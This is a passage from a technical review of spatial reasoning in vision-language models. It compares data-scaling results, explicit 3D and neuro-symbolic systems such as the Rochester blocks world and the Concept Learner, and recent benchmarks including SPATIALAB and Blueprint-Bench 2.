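| VSI-590K, Cambrian model | 590,667 | VSI-Bench | 35.7 → 69.2 |
| CLEVR, FiLM from scratch | 699,989 | CLEVR | untrained → 97.7 |
| SenseNova-SI-8M, InternVL3-8B | about 8 million | VSI-Bench | 42.1 → 68.7 |

The critics expected each new domain to need about as much data as CLEVR. Several of these gains required a tiny fraction of that, though the small datasets mostly added one narrow skill to a model that could already do most of the task. Brown and colleagues generated more than 200,000 simulated questions for SIMS-V, but found that a model trained on 5,000 could compete with models trained on far more data.

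The number of examples is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. Ten thousand questions in VSI-Bench's own format, about similar rooms, raised one model's score by 20 points, while eight million questions of more varied kinds raised another's by 27. Judging by the tests without video, much of the gain from the smaller set probably came from learning which answers are typical.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a model on each part of VSI-590K separately. The model scored 28.5 on VSI-Bench before this training. Training on 5,187 questions about S3DIS, a collection of scanned buildings, raised the score to 41.6, while 60,207 questions from another collection of real videos raised it to 41.0. The score was 56.3 with 92,145 questions from ScanNet and 45.6 with 176,774 from the rendered interiors of Hypersim. The three most useful sources also supplied VSI-Bench's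 videos, although the training and test rooms were different. Training on all ten sources together gave 63.2.

Training on a large dataset from the wrong domain can even make a model worse. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, a general-purpose VLM, separately on each of ten datasets and averaged its scores on five spatial benchmarks. Training on CLEVR alone lowered the average from 38.3 to 27.4, not far above the 23.7 expected from guessing. Training on VQA alone, which has photographs and questions written by people, lowered it even more, to 26.4, so CLEVR's artificial images can't be the main reason for the loss. Training on one style of question and short answer may have damaged abilities the model already had.

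Four of the ten datasets seemed to raise the average, including the small Visual Spatial Reasoning set. These gains are doubtful because Cai and colleagues give two very different starting scores for one of the five benchmarks, ViewSpatial-Bench. With the higher score, the model's original average would be about 41, and only one dataset would raise it, by less than a point.

### How much does pretraining pay for?

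The usual reply to the critics is that most of the training can be done once, in pretraining, and reused across many domains. Yang and colleagues tested part of this claim by fine-tuning four versions of a model on the same VSI-590K questions. The version with the least earlier training had a pretrained image encoder and a pretrained language model, and had been trained only to connect them. The version with the most had also been trained on millions of questions about images and 3 million about videos.

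| | Before VSI-590K | After VSI-590K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least prepared | 21.4 | 57.2 |
| Best prepared | 35.7 | 69.2 |

Training on the spatial questions raised both versions' scores on VSI-Bench by about 35 points, and the better model kept most of the lead its earlier training had given it. For this benchmark, general training on images and video did not substitute for spatial data.

After the spatial training, the best-prepared model's score on EgoSchema, a test of understanding first-person video, fell from 77.0 to 55.2. When Yang and colleagues mixed in a similar amount of general video data, the model scored 77.3 on EgoSchema and 65.1 on VSI-Bench. Training for a new domain can therefore require a lot of old data as well as new data, so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

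Pretraining on web captions gives a model few clear examples of spatial relations. Kamath, Hessel and Chang searched LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, for common spatial words such as "under" and "left of". These words appeared in less than 0.2 percent of captions. Some of those captions didn't make clear whose left they meant, and others described nothing visible in the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) later checked samples by hand in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* and estimated that only about 0.1 percent of captions described a visible spatial relation. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent.

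They attribute this to how people normally talk. Someone with a picture of two pets writes "a cat and a dog", because saying that the cat is left of the dog would suggest that its position mattered. More captions of the same kind would leave out the same information. The study compared 32 versions of CLIP with different model sizes and amounts of training data, up to two billion image-caption pairs, and found that increasing either one did not improve performance on spatial questions.

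But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Even 0.1 percent of two billion is about two million captions, almost three times the number of questions in CLEVR's training set. In the 2023 study, Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 4 million captions containing spatial words, and its average score on three spatial tests rose only from 41.8 to 42.2 percent. Random guessing would score 41.7 percent. They suggest that CLIP rarely needs to understand these words to do well in training. CLIP learns by matching each picture to its own caption among thousands of others, and two captions in the same batch almost never differ only in "on" and "under".

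Cleaner examples worked better, but the gains were narrow. After fine-tuning on 300,000 examples built from annotated photographs, CLIP improved by an average of 14.6 points on two tests built the same way, but lost 4.3 points on What'sUp, a set of staged photographs showing, for instance, a mug on, under, left of or right of a table.

These results show the limits of CLIP and its captions more than the limits of pretraining in general. In the 2026 study, the VLM Qwen2-VL-7B scored 98.3 percent on part of What'sUp, where the versions of CLIP scored between 26 and 31 percent. Some commercial models from 2024 did equally well. Their developers had not published the training data, so we can't tell from the scores how many spatial examples this took. But people can collect such examples deliberately. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions.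 With a general instruction, 8 of the captions included spatial relations, compared with 17 and 21 with two instructions that asked for objects' positions.

Examples are also spread very unevenly across relations. Ogezi and Shi (2025), in *SpaRE*, found that the most common 17 percent of relations account for about 90 percent of the spatial examples in popular datasets. "On", "left" and "under" are common, while "facing", "opposite" and "surrounding" are rare. A model can therefore see a lot of spatial data and still get little practice with most of the 66 relations in the earlier calculation.

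Ogezi and Shi tried to fill the gap without collecting new pictures. They had a language model turn detailed descriptions of 455,000 photographs into 3.4 million questions and answers, and found errors in about 4 percent of a sample. Fine-tuning VLMs on this set improved their results on part of What'sUp by up to 49 percent. Because the photographs cover many subjects, the set isn't tied to one domain as CLEVR is. But more examples may not help with every rare relation, as the results on Visual Spatial Reasoning suggested.

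### Where the gains flatten

Cai and colleagues provide the most detailed scaling results. They fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on increasing amounts of their data mixture and tested it at each size. The mixture included VSI-590K and MindCube's own training set, so VSI-Bench and MindCube are close to in-domain tests. Experts wrote the MMSI-Bench questions by hand, and SITE combines more than thirty datasets.

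| Training examples | VSI-Bench | MindCube | MMSI-Bench | SITE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.1 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| 1 million | 56.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 44.5 |
| 2 million | 60.3 | 76.2 | 39.6 | 47.1 |
| 3 million | 64.4 | 81.1 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
| 5 million | 65.9 | 81.7 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| 8 million | 68.7 | 85.6 | 43.3 | 47.7 |

Scores on MMSI-Bench and SITE had nearly stopped rising by 2 or 3 million examples. The other two benchmarks kept improving, by 4 to 5 points each over the last 5 million examples. Out-of-domain accuracy rose with in-domain accuracy at first, but by less, and it leveled off sooner. The in-domain gains are also somewhat smaller than they look, because the final model scored 52.5 on MindCube with the pictures removed.

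People score 97.2 on MMSI-Bench. The model's score rose 1.4 points as its training data grew from 3 million to 8 million examples, or 0.28 points per million. Even if the gains slowed no further, it would need more than 190 million additional examples to match the human score. Cai and colleagues think that more data alone is unlikely to produce human-level spatial ability.

Results from a video generator trained to solve visual puzzles are a little more encouraging. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), its score on familiar types of task rose from 0.41 to about 0.77 at 400,000 examples and then leveled off. By 500,000 examples, its score on unfamiliar types had risen from 0.33 to 0.61, a gain about four fifths as large. But the gap between the two scores almost doubled, from 0.08 to 0.15. Both kinds of task belong to the same suite, which may have made transfer easier. *MultihopSpatial*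 (2026) also reports gains on five outside benchmarks after training a VLM only on its own spatial questions.

### More data can strengthen a shortcut

A model's average score can rise even as it relies more on a shortcut. One such shortcut is to assume that the higher object in a picture is farther away, which is usually true in photographs, as it is in CLEVR. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted EmbSpatial-Bench's depth questions by whether this shortcut works. The shortcut gives the right answer to 976 questions and the wrong answer to 129, with the rest too close to call.

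They then fine-tuned three VLMs on up to 2 million examples from five spatial datasets, including SAT. Each cell of the table lists percent accuracy where the shortcut works, followed by percent accuracy where it fails.

| Training examples | Molmo-7B | NVILA-Lite-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.5 / 34.9 | 49.0 / 27.1 | 54.7 / 32.6 |
| 80,000 | 60.6 / 29.5 | 57.7 / 15.5 | 50.6 / 30.2 |
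| 400,000 | 62.7 / 27.1 | 61.1 / 34.1 | 52.6 / 27.1 |
| 800,000 | 65.2 / 34.1 | 63.2 / 38.8 | 55.8 / 26.4 |
| 2 million | 65.3 / 39.5 | 60.7 / 41.1 | 60.9 / 24.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL became steadily worse at the exceptions. Because these are rare in the benchmark, its accuracy on the two groups combined still rose by more than 4 points. Min and colleagues conclude that more data intensifies the bias, but at 2 million examples this is true of only one of their three models. Molmo and NVILA ended up better at the exceptions than they began, and the gap between each model's scores on the two groups narrowed slightly. Both had got worse after the first 80,000 examples, so a study that stopped there would have given the wrong impression of them.

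All three models were trained on the same mixture of data, so its size can't explain why they differed. With only 129 exceptions, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that adding ordinary examples is an unreliable way to remove a shortcut that works for most of them. Choosing more examples in which the higher object is nearer would be more direct.

### Do larger scenes need larger training sets?

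Few studies vary only the complexity of a scene, as a test of the last part of the critics' prediction would require. Yang and colleagues came fairly close by joining videos of separate rooms into long tours and asking for the total number of some object. Their 7B model scored 73.2 on VSI-Bench's counting questions, but only 0.6 on ten-minute tours when it received one frame per second. With 128 frames spread evenly over the tour, it scored 16.0. The model had trained on tours of several rooms, but it failed when the tours included a few more.

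The researchers improved the results without training the model on longer tours. The model learned to predict the next frame, and a large prediction error marked the start of a new segment. It then counted the objects in each segment, and the system added up the counts. In a version of the test that requires the total at ten points during the video, this method scored 38 on ten-minute tours and about 28 on two-hour ones. Breaking the problem into familiar parts produced some of the improvement that the critics expected from more data.

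But the method relies on the video never returning to a room. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) points out that this is true of the tours, so adding up the segments never counts an object twice. When the same video plays several times in a row, the correct total stays the same, but a system that simply adds will overcount. To count correctly in a real building, a model would also have to recognize a room it had already visited, perhaps from another door.

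## Do systems with explicit spatial models carry over better?

Instead of a trained network, the Rochester group used an explicit model, with a 3D copy of the scene and written rules for what each spatial word means. People can inspect such a system and extend it without collecting thousands of examples. By the critics' own standard, though, people should also accept its answers about real scenes, and moving it to a new domain should take less work than building a new training set.

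### The Rochester blocks world

In 2019, Platonov and colleagues tested a system that answers spoken questions about blocks on a table about 1.5 meters square. The blocks are 15-centimeter cubes with red, green or blue stripes, and each is named after the company logo on it. Two Kinect depth cameras track the blocks, and the system copies their positions into a 3D scene in Blender, which it uses for all spatial calculations. An animated character called David gives the answers.

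Suppose someone asks David which blue blocks are on both the Toyota block and the Burger King block. A speech recognizer first turns the question into text. A hand-built parser then matches the text against patterns, first for the whole sentence and then for its phrases, and builds a logical formula close to the English wording. Next, a constraint solver removes every block that isn't blue and applies the rule for "on" to the rest. In Platonov and colleagues' example, the Target block gets a certainty of 0.87, the Texaco block 0.76 and the Toyota block 0. David's answer separates the confident results from the doubtful ones.

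None of this required a large training set. Three volunteers supplied about 500 questions with answers, and the group used a filtered selection to guide its programming. The parser took a few weeks to write.

For the test, five volunteers from the department moved the blocks, asked questions in their own words and graded the answers. The system answered 329 of their 388 questions, and the speech recognizer evidently garbled the other 59. Of the 329 answers, 66.6 percent were fully correct, 13.7 percent partly correct and 19.8 percent wrong. The system gave fully correct answers to 56 percent of all 388 questions.

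In a separate count, the parser interpreted 74 percent of 635 questions correctly. Just over half of its failures came from speech recognition, as when "Starbucks block" became "Starbucks bloke". Without those cases, its accuracy was about 86 percent. Some of the remaining failures involved ordinary wording that the patterns didn't cover, such as "Which blocks are by the NVidia block?" New phrasing also caused trouble for the networks trained on CLEVR, but a programmer could fix each of these cases in the parser by adding a pattern.

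Kane and colleagues then added a memory to the system. Whenever somebody moves a block, the system records where the block started and ended. It can reconstruct an earlier scene by working backward from the current positions, which lets it answer questions such as "Did the Target block ever touch the Texaco block?" Four student volunteers asked 472 well-formed questions, and the system answered 53 percent correctly and another 5 percent partly correctly.

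The parser parsed about 94 percent of these questions correctly, so at least 170 of the 197 wrong answers followed a correct parse. A major difficulty was working out what people had left unsaid. Someone who asks "What blocks did I move before the Twitter block?" probably means shortly before, while someone who asks "How many blocks did I move before the Twitter block?" probably means since the session began. The system assumed "recently" in both cases.

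Because of the pandemic, Kane and colleagues ran this test on a virtual copy of the table, without cameras or speech recognition. The other main components were the same, but the test provides no evidence about perception, and its scenes were as synthetic as CLEVR's.

The group didn't run a neural network on its volunteers' questions or its own system on CLEVR, so neither study compares the two approaches. The nearest neural result is probably FiLM's on the human-written CLEVR questions, where it scored below the Rochester system's 66.6 percent before fine-tuning and above it afterward. Those questions were about pictures rather than a real table, and the people who asked them didn't grade the answers, so the scores don't show which approach is better.

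### From blocks to rooms

The group wrote the system's rules for blocks, which are unusually convenient because they are all the same shape, their centers are a good guide to where they are, and their logos make them easy to tell apart. Platonov and Schubert had already applied the same approach to furnished rooms in 2018, and many of the rules carried over. For instance, dividing a distance by the objects' sizes works for sofas as well as cubes.

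But the rooms needed information that the blocks did not. The distance from a chair to a wall's center doesn't show whether the chair is near the wall, so the researchers labeled walls as flat and used the distance to the surface instead. They also marked the parts of objects that people normally use, because "a magnet on the fridge" usually means one on the door. They made most of the 3D models themselves because public models weren't divided into suitable parts.

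The program received all of this directly from Blender and didn't have to recognize a fridge through a camera. The 2018 study therefore shows that rules for spatial words can carry over once people have supplied the objects, their parts and their uses. It doesn't show that the full Rochester system could work in a room, a step Kane and colleagues still listed as future work in 2020.

In their 2021 study, Platonov and colleagues compared their rules with small neural networks, but only for judging single relations between objects in 52 computer-made rooms. Although the networks also did well, the researchers prefer the rules, mainly because they can use them to explain a judgment, such as that two objects are not "next to" each other because they are at different heights.

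### Learned concepts and written programs

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, described a system that combines the two approaches. People write the operations, such as filter and count, and the system learns from questions and answers what "red" or "left" looks like. The tests on restyled pictures and Super-CLEVR described earlier included this system, NSCL, and the Rochester group had singled out its near-perfect CLEVR scores.

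A detector first draws a box around each object, and a network describes the object and its surroundings with a list of numbers. For each attribute, such as color, the system learns a function that turns this list into a position in a "color space". Each color word also has a learned position there, called a concept embedding. If s is the similarity between the object's position and that of "red", the probability that the object is red is

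P(red) = σ((s − γ) / τ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and γ and τ are constants. With γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, for illustration, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0 gives 0.12. For "left", the system does much the same with the joined lists of two objects.

A recurrent network translates the question into a program, with the help of hand-coded rules that pick out words such as "cube" and "left". The system then runs the program on the probabilities. Here is how it might answer "What color is the cube left of the sphere?", with made-up numbers:

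| Step | Red cube | Blue cylinder | Green sphere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the sphere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Find what is left of it | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Keep the cubes | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

In the last step, the system assigns each object the smaller of its current probability and its probability of being a cube. It then reads the color mainly from the first object and answers "red".

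Every step is arithmetic, so training can work backward from a wrong answer to adjust the concepts. The part that writes the programs learns by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. Mao and colleagues had to start with short questions about a few objects and increase the difficulty gradually. When they began with crowded scenes, the system's perception remained no better than chance. FiLM had a similar problem with relational statements in ShapeWorld.

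The hand-written operations greatly reduced the need for data. With a tenth of CLEVR's training images, the Concept Learner scored 98.9 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for MAC and 54.2 percent for the module network TbD. MAC has to learn how to count as well as what to count. Giving it the outlines of the objects raised its score only to 68.4 percent, so the Concept Learner's advantage didn't come mainly from knowing where the objects were. But the Concept Learner's detector had also trained on 4,000 CLEVR pictures with a box marked around every object.

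### How far the learned concepts carried

Mao and colleagues trained the Concept Learner and three networks on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, then tested them on scenes with more objects and on longer questions. The table gives percent accuracy. IEP is an earlier module network by Johnson and colleagues.

| Test | MAC | IEP | TbD | Concept Learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
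| Small scenes, short questions | 97.3 | 96.1 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Small scenes, all questions | not tested | 92.1 | 94.5 | 98.9 |
| All scenes, short questions | 92.9 | 91.5 | 94.3 | 98.7 |
| All scenes, all questions | not tested | 90.9 | 91.9 | 98.8 |

The Concept Learner lost almost nothing, while the module networks lost 5 to 7 points on the hardest test. But in every system that writes programs, the program-writing component had already trained on the full dataset, including the long questions. The test therefore shows that the Concept Learner could run longer programs on larger scenes, but not that it could interpret longer sentences than it had seen.

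On the color swap, the Concept Learner scored 98.8 percent with the old palettes and 98.9 percent with the new ones, whereas FiLM had dropped by more than 20 points. But Mao and colleagues had trained the Concept Learner's attribute functions beforehand and then frozen them. When the system learned its concepts directly from the restricted palettes, it used color to recognize shape and generalized poorly. Its programs were explicit, but its concepts were learned, so they could pick up the same shortcut as an ordinary network.

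The concepts were also useful in a new task. Mao and colleagues wrote a small set of operations for checking captions such as "There is a box right of a cylinder" and trained a new parser, but left the visual part unchanged. The system judged 97.0 percent of captions correctly, compared with 68.9 percent for a standard image-and-text network. However, TbD also scored 97.0 percent on captions that could be rephrased as ordinary CLEVR questions. The main advantage of separate concepts was that the system could also handle the other captions. All the pictures were synthetic, so this did not test transfer to a new visual domain.

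For natural images, Mao and colleagues used photographs in which people had marked the regions needed to answer each question. They trained the system on about 63,500 of these photographs, using an object detector trained on COCO and an existing grammar parser. The system did about as well as MAC and a simple network that scores each possible answer. The large advantage it had on CLEVR was gone, much as P-NSVQA's lead over the standard version disappeared on GQA. In one example, the system correctly answered a question about a cake after locating a dish instead.

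This result also came from retraining the design, so it doesn't show whether concepts learned from CLEVR would work in photographs. The Concept Learner still learned "left" from CLEVR's answers, and running a program correctly doesn't bring that definition closer to ordinary English.

### Rebuilding the scene in 3D

The Rochester system constructs a 3D layout, but the Concept Learner doesn't. In *Bridging Language and Scenes through Explicit 3-D Model Construction*, Dong, Das and Sifa (2025) tested whether constructing one would help. They kept NSVQA's question parser and program executor but replaced the network that estimates where objects are.

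Their system, MC4VQA, detects the objects and places them in a virtual 3D scene. It then calculates where each would appear in the picture, compares that with where the detector found it, and moves the virtual object to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the two nearly match. Dong and colleagues gave NSVQA the same new detector and compared the two systems:

| Test | NSVQA | MC4VQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
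| Ordinary CLEVR | 99.93% | 99.94% |
| New camera positions | 98.39% | 99.80% |
| Objects closer together | 97.90% | 99.30% |
| Closer together in a smaller area | 97.60% | 99.00% |

The reconstruction made no real difference on ordinary CLEVR, but it reduced errors by almost 90 percent when the camera moved. This makes sense because NSVQA had learned to estimate positions from pictures that all had nearly the same camera angle, while the geometry of projection works from any angle. When NSVQA made mistakes on pictures with the moved camera, it had often misjudged the position of an object close to another.

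These changes were mild, since the test used the same shapes, colors and materials as CLEVR. The detector had also trained on 4,000 CLEVR images, although Dong and colleagues describe their method as needing no training data for spatial properties. The method has trouble when only a sliver of an object is visible, because several positions fit the picture equally well. It can also place two solid objects partly inside each other.

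### Teaching geometry without spatial questions

VLMs can use 3D information too. VLM-3R, the model that did well on room sizes in VSI-Bench, receives extra features from a network designed for 3D reconstruction. In the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, it scored 80.5 percent on VSI-Bench's direction questions, far above the other models. Yet it scored only 48.3 percent on BLINK's spatial relations questions and 47.6 percent on its depth questions, both about chance. VLM-3R had also trained on spatial questions about rooms like those in VSI-Bench, so its 3D features may not have caused the gap, but they evidently weren't enough for its skill to carry over.

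Yeh and colleagues propose GASP (Geometric-Aware Spatial Priors), a method that uses 3D information only during training. It is meant to teach a VLM which points in two video frames show the same spot in the world, without asking it any spatial questions.

They attach a small network to every layer of the VLM's language model. For a point in one frame, this network measures the similarity s between that point's patch and each candidate patch in the other frames. The first penalty is

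−log(exp(s₁ / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all candidates)

where s₁ is the similarity to the correct patch and τ is a constant. The penalty is small when the correct patch is much more similar than the others.

This can fail when two objects look alike, so a second penalty uses depth. Suppose a scene has two identical chairs, 2 and 6 meters away, and the nearer one is the correct match. If the model weights them equally, its estimated depth is their average, 4 meters. The penalty is the error divided by the sum of the true and estimated depths, so it is 2 / 6, or 0.33. If the model gives the nearer chair 90 percent of the weight, the estimate is 2.4 meters and the penalty falls to 0.4 / 4.4, or 0.09.

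The training used about 1.75 million short sequences from real videos. Software estimated the camera positions and depths, so nobody had to write questions or label objects. Yeh and colleagues mixed in 100,000 general questions about videos to preserve the model's other abilities. After training, they discarded the extra network, leaving an ordinary VLM that takes only images and text as input.

They also trained control models on the general video questions alone. The table gives scores for the control and GASP versions of two VLMs. The last column shows what a model would score by always giving the most common answer or, for BLINK's relations and depth, by guessing.

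| Questions | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Without looking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position (All-Angles Bench) | 22.7 → 40.9 | 34.1 → 52.8 | – |
| Number of objects (VSI-Bench) | 23.5 → 52.5 | 33.8 → 41.6 | 62.1 |
| Direction (VSI-Bench) | 32.4 → 41.2 | 34.3 → 40.6 | 47.9 |
| Order of appearance (VSI-Bench) | 11.5 → 22.0 | 26.5 → 35.0 | 25.2 |
| Route planning (VSI-Bench) | 24.7 → 32.5 | 26.8 → 30.4 | 28.4 |
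| Spatial relations (BLINK) | 53.1 → 47.6 | 80.2 → 88.8 | about 50 |
| Depth (BLINK) | 44.4 → 48.4 | 78.9 → 80.7 | about 50 |
| Camera movement (BLINK) | 42.1 → 57.1 | 41.5 → 53.4 | about 56 |

Yeh and colleagues emphasize LLaVA's 29-point gain in counting, but the model would still have scored higher by always giving the most common answer. So would both models on direction. Some of these gains may come from giving more plausible answers rather than using the video better. Both models gained about 18 points on camera position, the task closest to the training. Qwen's gains on spatial relations and order of appearance are also convincing, because its final scores were well above those in the last column.

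LLaVA, however, scored 5.5 points lower on spatial relations. Qwen lost 1.2 points on All-Angles Bench's questions about manipulating objects and 1.9 points on NextQA, a test about actions in videos, although it improved on two other general video tests.

Another comparison is stronger evidence for GASP. Yeh and colleagues turned the same point matches into ordinary questions, such as which labeled point in the second picture corresponds to a marked spot in the first. Training on these questions barely changed most scores and lowered both models' camera-position scores by about 3 points. Since the videos and matches were the same, GASP's gains must have come from how it used them.

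It is less clear that better matching itself leads to better answers. GASP raised the models' accuracy at matching points from below 5 percent to over 70 percent in the best layer. But when Yeh and colleagues allowed training to change more of Qwen's weights, its average matching accuracy rose from 26.7 to 32.5 percent while its score on All-Angles Bench fell from 43.4 to 38.9. They suspect the extra training had begun to damage the model's language abilities.

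### Who supplies the structure?

An explicit system makes errors easier to find. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, the Concept Learner looked for a blue metal cylinder, found none and stopped. Its record showed that it had labeled the cylinder as rubber. A network like FiLM would have given an answer without showing which step had failed.

But people have to extend the hand-written parts for each new domain. Mao and colleagues had to add two operations when they applied the Concept Learner to scenes from the game Minecraft, though the existing ones were still useful. One of the new operations picks out an extreme, such as the closest animal. The team also had to generate 10,000 new scenes. The system scored 93.3 percent, 5.6 points more than NSVQA, which had trained on more detailed labels.

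Language models can now do some of this programming. For each question, the model writes a short program that calls tools such as an object detector or a depth estimator. This removes the need for a hand-built parser, and the model can probably already interpret "by the NVidia block" as near it. CoQAH divided the work more simply, with GPT-4 putting template questions to a network trained on CLEVR. GPT-4 caused the largest share of the system's mistakes.

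Systems with better programs still depend on perception. The Concept Learner did much worse when Zhang and colleagues restyled CLEVR's pictures, even though the questions and operations stayed the same. The Rochester group avoided much of this problem by putting logos on its blocks. In an ordinary kitchen, a detector has to find the kettle and the stove and place them at the right depth before any rule for "left" or "behind" can give the right answer.

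## How well do the strongest general models handle unfamiliar real scenes?

People have to prepare an explicit system for each new domain by supplying its rules, detectors or object labels. The strongest general-purpose VLMs are supposed to answer questions about a kitchen or a half-built shelf without such preparation. If broad pretraining has produced the carry-over that Kane and colleagues expected to be missing, these models should do well on real scenes without fine-tuning for the test. Models from 2025 fell well short of people. By October 2026, the best model had matched people on one difficult test, though that test gives full marks to a plan with left and right swapped.

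### Cluttered photographs

Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, tested more than 25 VLMs on real photographs. They found some pictures on the web and took others themselves, indoors and outdoors. The average picture has about 21 objects, 12 of them only partly visible, whereas CLEVR's scenes have at most ten. Annotators wrote the 1,400 questions, which fall into six categories and 30 narrower types. They cover, for example, the position or size of an object, whether a stack is stable, and whether there is a path between two places.

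Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open-ended version answered in the model's own words. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the open-ended answers. On a sample that people also graded, it agreed with the majority human judgment 88 percent of the time.

GPT-5-mini had the best open-ended score of any model, 40.93 percent, compared with 64.93 percent for people. The table gives percent accuracy for both versions of the questions.

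| Category | GPT-5-mini, open-ended | People, open-ended | GPT-5-mini, multiple choice | People, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative position | 49.5 | 69.8 | 62.7 | 91.5 |
| Depth and hidden objects | 34.8 | 50.2 | 54.8 | 74.1 |
| Orientation | 37.1 | 70.3 | 60.4 | 91.6 |
| Size and scale | 42.5 | 65.5 | 44.8 | 88.9 |
| Navigation | 37.1 | 62.9 | 56.5 | 87.8 |
| 3D geometry | 45.4 | 73.5 | 48.7 | 93.7 |
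| All questions | 40.9 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 87.6 |

GPT-5-mini scored lowest on depth in the open-ended version, but so did people, who got only half of the depth questions right. The model trailed people least on depth, by 15 points, and most on orientation, by 33.

The human scores also suggest that some open-ended questions have more than one reasonable answer. If people had known 65 percent of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, they would have scored about 74 percent on multiple choice. They scored 87.6 percent, so the options probably helped them understand what was being asked. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives 56 percent, slightly more than its actual score, so the options apparently did little for it beyond letting it guess.

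The open model InternVL3.5-72B had the best multiple-choice score, 54.93 percent, but scored only 23.36 percent when answering in its own words. The two models would have seemed about equal on multiple choice alone.

All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones have since appeared. GPT-5-mini was also a smaller version of OpenAI's main model at the time.

### Floor plans from photographs

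In a more recent test, *Blueprint-Bench*, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (2025) asked models to turn photographs of an apartment's rooms into a floor plan of the whole apartment. They chose this task because models have seen many photographs of rooms but probably haven't had much practice at reconstructing a plan from them. Most of the models they tested in September 2025 did no better than a random baseline.

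Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a second version, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in May 2026. An AI agent works through 50 apartments one after another, using about 20 photographs of each to draw a plan that shows the rooms, their relative sizes and the connections between them. It can also write notes to use on later apartments.

Half of the raw score depends on which rooms the plan connects. The scoring program divides the number of connections found in both the model's plan and the true plan by the number found in either. Suppose a hall opens onto a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room. If a model draws three of these four connections and adds a false one between the kitchen and the living room, the plans share three of five distinct connections, which gives 0.6.

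The other half combines the number of doors in each room, how densely the rooms are connected, the total numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. Andon Labs rescales the result so a random baseline scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. According to Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, the scoring doesn't use a language model as a judge or compare the drawings directly.

The table gives selected scores from late October 2026.

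| Agent | Developer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 0.586 |
| People | – | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.265 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the top three when the second version came out. The best score had risen by more than half in about five months, which is fast progress on a task that probably wasn't common in training. Several slightly older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored no higher than the random baseline.

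Gemini 4 Carbon's tie with people is only approximate because people drew plans for 12 of the 50 apartments, and those 12 may have been easier or harder than the rest. Comparing the model and people on the same 12 would be fairer.

The scoring also ignores the difference between left and right, which matters a great deal for spatial language. Before comparing two plans, the program allows for any quarter turn or mirror reflection, so a plan that swaps left and right throughout the apartment gets the same score as the correct one. Accepting rotated plans makes sense because the photographs don't show compass direction. But a mirrored plan describes a different apartment, and someone following it would turn left where they should turn right, and vice versa. Room sizes don't directly affect the score either, although the agents have to draw them.

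Gemini 4 Carbon has matched people at working out which rooms connect, though the human sample was small. This is a real spatial ability that requires recognizing the same doorway or piece of furniture from different sides, but it isn't evidence that the model uses "left" as people do.

Some of the score may also come from knowing what apartments are usually like. Bathrooms often open off halls, and Andon Labs reports that the best models use their notes to collect knowledge about typical layouts. Using such knowledge is legitimate, since people do it too, but an agent that relied on it heavily would do worse in an unusual building. Giving the agents only a list of the rooms, without photographs, would show how well they can score from this knowledge alone, as similar tests did for VSI-Bench.

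Two other recent scores are high but lack a human comparison. GPT-6 Astra found the mistake in photographs of badly assembled IKEA furniture about 80 percent of the time, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). The best model in November 2025 scored 28 percent. The task requires fairly fine judgments, such as whether a bracket faces the wrong way. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87 percent on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems.

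### Seeing wrongly and reasoning wrongly

Even strong models make mistakes, and what a mistake shows about a model's understanding depends on which step went wrong. Suppose a cup stands behind a vase, and a model answers that the cup is in front. The model may have applied "in front of" correctly to a wrong estimate of the cup's distance. Or it may have judged both distances correctly but never learned how "in front of" depends on them.

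A second photograph taken from the side, or a depth camera measurement, could correct the first mistake. Neither would correct the second, because the model would still be unable to use the distances. Only the second mistake is a missing concept of the kind Kane and colleagues described. The first would be a failure of perception, which could happen even in the Rochester system if its cameras recorded a block in the wrong place.

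In their survey of spatial tasks, Liu and colleagues add a step, understanding, between perception and reasoning. Perception extracts information from the picture, understanding assembles it into a coherent layout, and reasoning changes that layout, for instance by imagining the scene from another side. They suspect that many failures begin early because developers train image encoders mainly to match pictures with words, not to record 3D geometry.

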